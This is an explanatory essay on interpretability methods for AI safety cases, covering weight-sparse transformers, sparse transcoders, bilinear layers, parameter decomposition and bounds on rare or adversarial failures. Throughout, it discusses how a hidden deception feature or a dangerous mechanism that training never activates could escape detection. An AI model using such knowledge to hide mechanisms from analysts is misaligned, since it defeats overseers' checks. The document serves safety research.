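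The researchers have another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient study of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless, but a record of how they developed during training might still help. A developer would need to keep this record from the start, so the approach might not work for existing models.

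### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

An accurate estimate of a model's failure rate would be valuable for ordinary use. If a model failed on one request in a trillion and handled a billion requests a day, the developer could expect about one failure every three years. Confirming such a low rate by testing would take trillions of trials without a failure.

An attacker doesn't draw requests from that distribution. There are about $10^{141}$ possible prompts of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model failed on only $10^{-15}$ of them, about $10^{126}$ prompts would still cause a failure, and an attacker needs only one. To exclude every failure, the analyst would have to show that the probability of failure is below $10^{-141}$. No estimate based on approximate independence could be trusted to that precision.

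An analyst can still use an estimated failure rate to bound the rate under attack if there is a limit on how much more likely the attacker can make any prompt than it was in the original distribution. If that limit is a factor of a million, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of a million, so a true rate of one in a trillion would become at most one in a million. Such a limit might hold for a shift in what ordinary users ask for, but someone who can send any prompt repeatedly can exceed it.

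*Competing with sampling* describes a way to account for attackers during training. One process would keep changing the distribution of inputs to make a catastrophe as likely as possible, while another changed the model to make it less likely. The developer would need a new estimate of the failure probability after every change and a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic output. The center's methods can't yet produce such estimates for trained language models.

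## Training models whose weights are easier to read

The methods so far must work with whatever weights ordinary training produces, and that training rewards good predictions, not readable weights. A developer could instead train the model, or its replacement, to use few connections, or choose an architecture whose computation is easier to write out from its weights. The ideal result for a safety claim would be a connection whose weight is exactly zero in the model people use, because then nobody has to prove that the connection is too weak to matter.

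### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

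These zeros are part of the model itself, so an analyst doesn't have to bound the errors of a replacement model. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. One neuron can directly affect another only if it writes to a channel that the other reads. Almost every pair of neurons in an ordinary model has some accidental overlap of this kind, but most pairs in these models have none, whatever the input.

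To test whether this makes the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and channels) that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

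One circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of opening mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

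Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The other 32 could matter on inputs outside the task. Suppose a program has opened two single-quoted strings and then opens a double-quoted one, and the head attends equally to all three marks. With values of −1 for single quotes and 1 for double quotes, it would copy $(-1 - 1 + 1)/3 = -1/3$ and favour the wrong closing mark. The other connections may well prevent this. An analyst would have to check them before claiming anything about all Python programs, but checking 41 connections is at least feasible.

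Other circuits are less isolated. The one that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two has 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the researchers' simplified account add another 1,217. Understanding the circuit still helped the researchers predict a failure. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text, so they predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, even in the full model, and the same attack worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

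A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging for reading weights without choosing a task first, though the finding does not cover every nonzero weight.

### From missing connections to missing routes

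A zero weight rules out only a direct connection. Suppose each neuron reads four channels and writes to four, in a model with 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons per layer. On average, 16 neurons in each layer read a given channel, and together they write to up to 64 others. If the connections were random, a signal from one channel could reach about 87% of the channels after two layers and nearly all of them after three. An analyst could list every route exactly, but would rarely find two channels with no route between them.

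Sparse weights should help more with bounds. In the invented pathway, the worst case for 100 features was ten times their typical sum. For $n$ contributions of equal size and random sign, this ratio is about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 45 for a neuron that reads all 2,048 channels and 2 for one that reads four. If the ratio compounded over eight layers, the final bound would be about 18 trillion times the typical value in a model with neurons of the first kind and 256 times in a model with neurons of the second. Nobody appears to have computed such bounds for a weight-sparse language model.

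Units can also affect each other without any connecting weight. The models still use softmax attention and normalization, so a unit can redirect attention or change the normalization denominator. The design also turns off all but the quarter of units with the largest activations at most points in the network, so a deception neuron that became more active could turn another neuron off. That neuron would have been the least active of those still on, so the effect should usually be small, but a zero weight between the two neurons doesn't rule it out.

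Sparse weights don't guarantee that each node has a clear meaning either. Gao and colleagues found that sparse models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other things, especially in harder tasks, although much less than ordinary models do.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Current AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software could make these models more efficient but that they can never match ordinary ones. The researchers also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leading language models will almost certainly not be trained this way.

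The researchers therefore tried to connect a weight-sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, simple maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

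A sparse model bridged to an ordinary model is another kind of replacement model, so conclusions from its exact zeros again need an error bound before they apply to the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, to support a safety case. That seems sensible when computation is limited, but the two models would then match least reliably outside those texts.

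### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiments with models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But Drori found that the search for small circuits could produce circuits that misrepresent the model.

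One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo went home," the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No sensible text follows this rule, so training should not have taught it to the model. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for predicting "he" or "she", which the model does learn, needed only about 10 nodes.

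In one pronoun circuit, the search deleted everything that determines which tokens an attention head attends to. The original head attends strongly to the name, while the head in the circuit attends equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were large only on names. An analyst who studied this circuit would miss how the original model finds the name.

Another test checked whether circuits generalise as the full model does. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could get the answer from the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori found a circuit that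 was accurate enough on the mixed-gender sentences in 77 of 100 runs, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

Normalization may explain part of this. Deleting most of a model makes the residual stream smaller, so the last normalization step magnifies whatever is left. A few nodes that barely mattered in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori held the normalization denominators at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and generalization improved in one model but worsened in another.

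Drori concludes that the search method is at fault and that these results provide little evidence about whether sparse weights are a good idea. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the original set them to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own circuits fail *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test in which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value it takes on real text.

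A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied to Drori that the problem comes from deleting all the other nodes at once. If one node adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, although each node affects it. The researcher recommended deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes instead, with some limits to keep the adversary from exploiting meaningless noise.

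This criticism doesn't affect the zeros in the full model, which are there whichever circuit an analyst extracts. But it weakens the argument that a deception neuron is harmless because it is missing from the circuit for a dangerous action, because the search may have left out a neuron that the model uses.

### Switching off virtual weights

For an existing model, the developer can train the replacement to have fewer connections. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori gave every virtual weight an on-off switch. Training sets the switches and penalises each connection left on. After training, the switches are the same for every input. This method addresses interference directly. It can also preserve suppression because a useful negative weight can stay on, whereas the corrections based on co-occurrence lose suppression.

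Drori tried this on Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and six layers. In the version with the most detailed results, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features and connections looked interpretable, but Drori doubted that they were clearer than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders. Drori drew no firm conclusion about whether the approach would work.

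Some of the problems were practical. Many features never activated, and reconstruction errors were high and accumulated from layer to layer. The switches also need a lot of memory, because their number grows with the square of the number of features. Drori suggests considering only about 1,000 possible connections for each feature, chosen according to which features are active together. That would make larger models feasible, but it would rule out most connections based on sampled text before training had tested them.

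The replacement also takes its attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model, so a feature can still act through either of them. Every feature also has an unrestricted connection to the token vectors. This may encourage the shortcuts described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, because an early feature that reads the tokens and writes the final result needs no connections to other features.

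The most serious limitation is that a connection switched off in the replacement may still exist in the original. Suppose the virtual weight from a deception feature to an action feature is 5, but the two are never active together in the training text. Training then does not penalize switching the connection off. On an unusual input where the deception feature has an activation of 1, the original model may still add 5 to the action feature's input, while the replacement adds nothing. The interference is now part of the error between the two models, where it is harder to see than in the map of connections. The switched-off connections would be reliable evidence only if the developer released the replacement instead of the original.

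### Layers that multiply instead of switching

Another approach is to make the MLP itself easy to analyse, so that researchers don't need a transcoder. Instead of the usual nonlinear function, a *bilinear* MLP multiplies two linear readings of its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\big((W_1\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_2\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that corresponding coordinates are multiplied. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such a layer without replacing it. For any output direction $\mathbf{u}$, a table $Q$ contains one fixed number for each pair of inputs, and the layer's output in that direction is exactly

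$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^{\top} Q\,\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

The vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the strength and sign of the effect of $\mathbf{v}_i$.

For example, suppose $x_1$ indicates the word "not" and $x_2$ indicates that a negative word is likely to come next. A layer that should respond only when both are present can compute

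$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the second term disappears and the output is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature activates when a negation word coincides with features that favour negative words such as "bad", and it then promotes positive words such as "good". Its table has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Those two terms alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for strong activations. The researchers also used the weights of a separate image classifier, without running it first, to design patterns that made it misread handwritten digits.

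Bilinear layers also make it easy to calculate a bound on their output. Normalization limits the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ to $d$, the number of dimensions, so the output in direction $\mathbf{u}$ can't exceed $d$ times the largest eigenvalue (or zero, if none is positive). If an analyst understands the two largest terms and every other eigenvalue is at most 0.001 in size, then in 1,000 dimensions the remaining terms together can change the output by at most 1 on any input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could prove bounds of this general kind, but don't prove any themselves.

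A zero in the table is also exact, so that pair of inputs never contributes to that output through that layer. But analysts want to know about features, and Pearce and colleagues still used sparse autoencoders to find them in language models. The features therefore depend on sampled text and don't reproduce the layer's input exactly. They also overlap, so most pairs have small accidental interactions, and there are far more pairs than features. Bilinear layers remove the error of replacing the MLP, but they don't remove interference or produce a complete list of features.

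Depth is another difficulty, because each bilinear MLP squares quantities that earlier layers may already have squared. After 16 layers, the output can contain products of 65,536 inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) studies transformers in which attention is also a product of linear readings, so each layer can be written as a polynomial. It compares these networks layer by layer, using their weights, because the full table for a deep network can be too large to write out. Two networks with a similarity score close to 1 could still differ greatly on a particular input.

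Replacing softmax in this way removes one of the hardest parts of explaining an attention pattern, because the attention a token receives no longer depends on how the other tokens score. But it also makes a head's contribution harder to bound, which is a disadvantage for worst-case claims. The amounts of attention can be negative and needn't sum to one, so the contribution is no longer guaranteed to lie between the smallest and largest values the head could copy. Without some other limit, a longer prompt could make the contribution larger.

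These models are much closer to practical use than weight-sparse ones. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear MLPs and attention needed only about 4% more data to match an ordinary model's loss. Allowing for the experiment's limitations, Riggs estimates the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The MLP neurons in many current models already multiply two readings, and differ from bilinear ones only because one reading passes through a nonlinear function. However, the interpretability results come from much smaller models, and nobody has yet used a 500-million-parameter bilinear model to prove that a pathway is absent.

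### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. Its early versions worked mainly on toy models and single layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looked for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

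$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes one direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains what the pieces don't capture. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token, and training tests those estimates with random and adversarial ablations.

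The researchers allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Together, all the pieces and the remainder exactly reproduce the original model. Leaving out only the remainder raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Because the remainder, $\Delta$, is an explicit matrix, an analyst can compute the most it could add to a layer's output on any input. It is much harder to compute such a limit for a transcoder's error.

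The method also appears to avoid splitting features into ever finer ones. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features. Two analysts who chose different dictionary sizes might therefore get much more similar lists of pieces than they would with transcoders.

Attention layers can be split in the same way, including behaviour spread over several heads. In one layer, a query piece and a key piece, both active on nearly every token, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while deleting other query pieces had little effect. For each head and each distance between tokens, the strength of such a pair comes almost entirely from the weights. But the softmax makes a head's attention to one token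 depend on the scores of the others, so these strengths alone don't determine where the head will attend.

But missing connections between the pieces are rarely exact zeros. If an early piece writes $\mathbf{u}_c$ to the residual stream and a later one reads $\mathbf{v}_{c'}$, the direct connection between them depends on

$$\mathbf{v}_{c'} \cdot \mathbf{u}_c$$

This is a virtual weight. Thousands of pieces share a stream with only 768 dimensions, so accidental overlaps remain even if the pieces describe each matrix correctly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that multiplying the pieces this way should produce the same kinds of interference as multiplying transcoder vectors.

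In parameter decomposition, the connections inside an MLP vary with the input because they pass through the model's original neurons, as connections between sparse autoencoder features do. Parameter decomposition therefore stays closer to the original computation than a transcoder does, but it lacks the transcoder's fixed weights across the layer.

The estimates of which pieces matter can produce a much smaller graph, but they come from sampled text and are hard to get right even for that text. When Bushnaq and colleagues built graphs for individual prompts, they found that adversarial deletion was important for identifying the pieces the model used, and they think this casts doubt on circuits found by simpler methods.

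For a safety claim, the most worrying mechanism is one that the training text never activates. Its weights would still be included in the sum of the pieces, but nothing in training would reward putting them in a separate piece. They could end up in pieces with ordinary functions or, if small enough, in the remainder. In a discussion of the method, a member of Bushnaq's team acknowledged a similar problem: the method can't tell apart mechanisms that are always active together. An analyst could therefore account for every weight in the model and still not find a separate piece for the dangerous mechanism.
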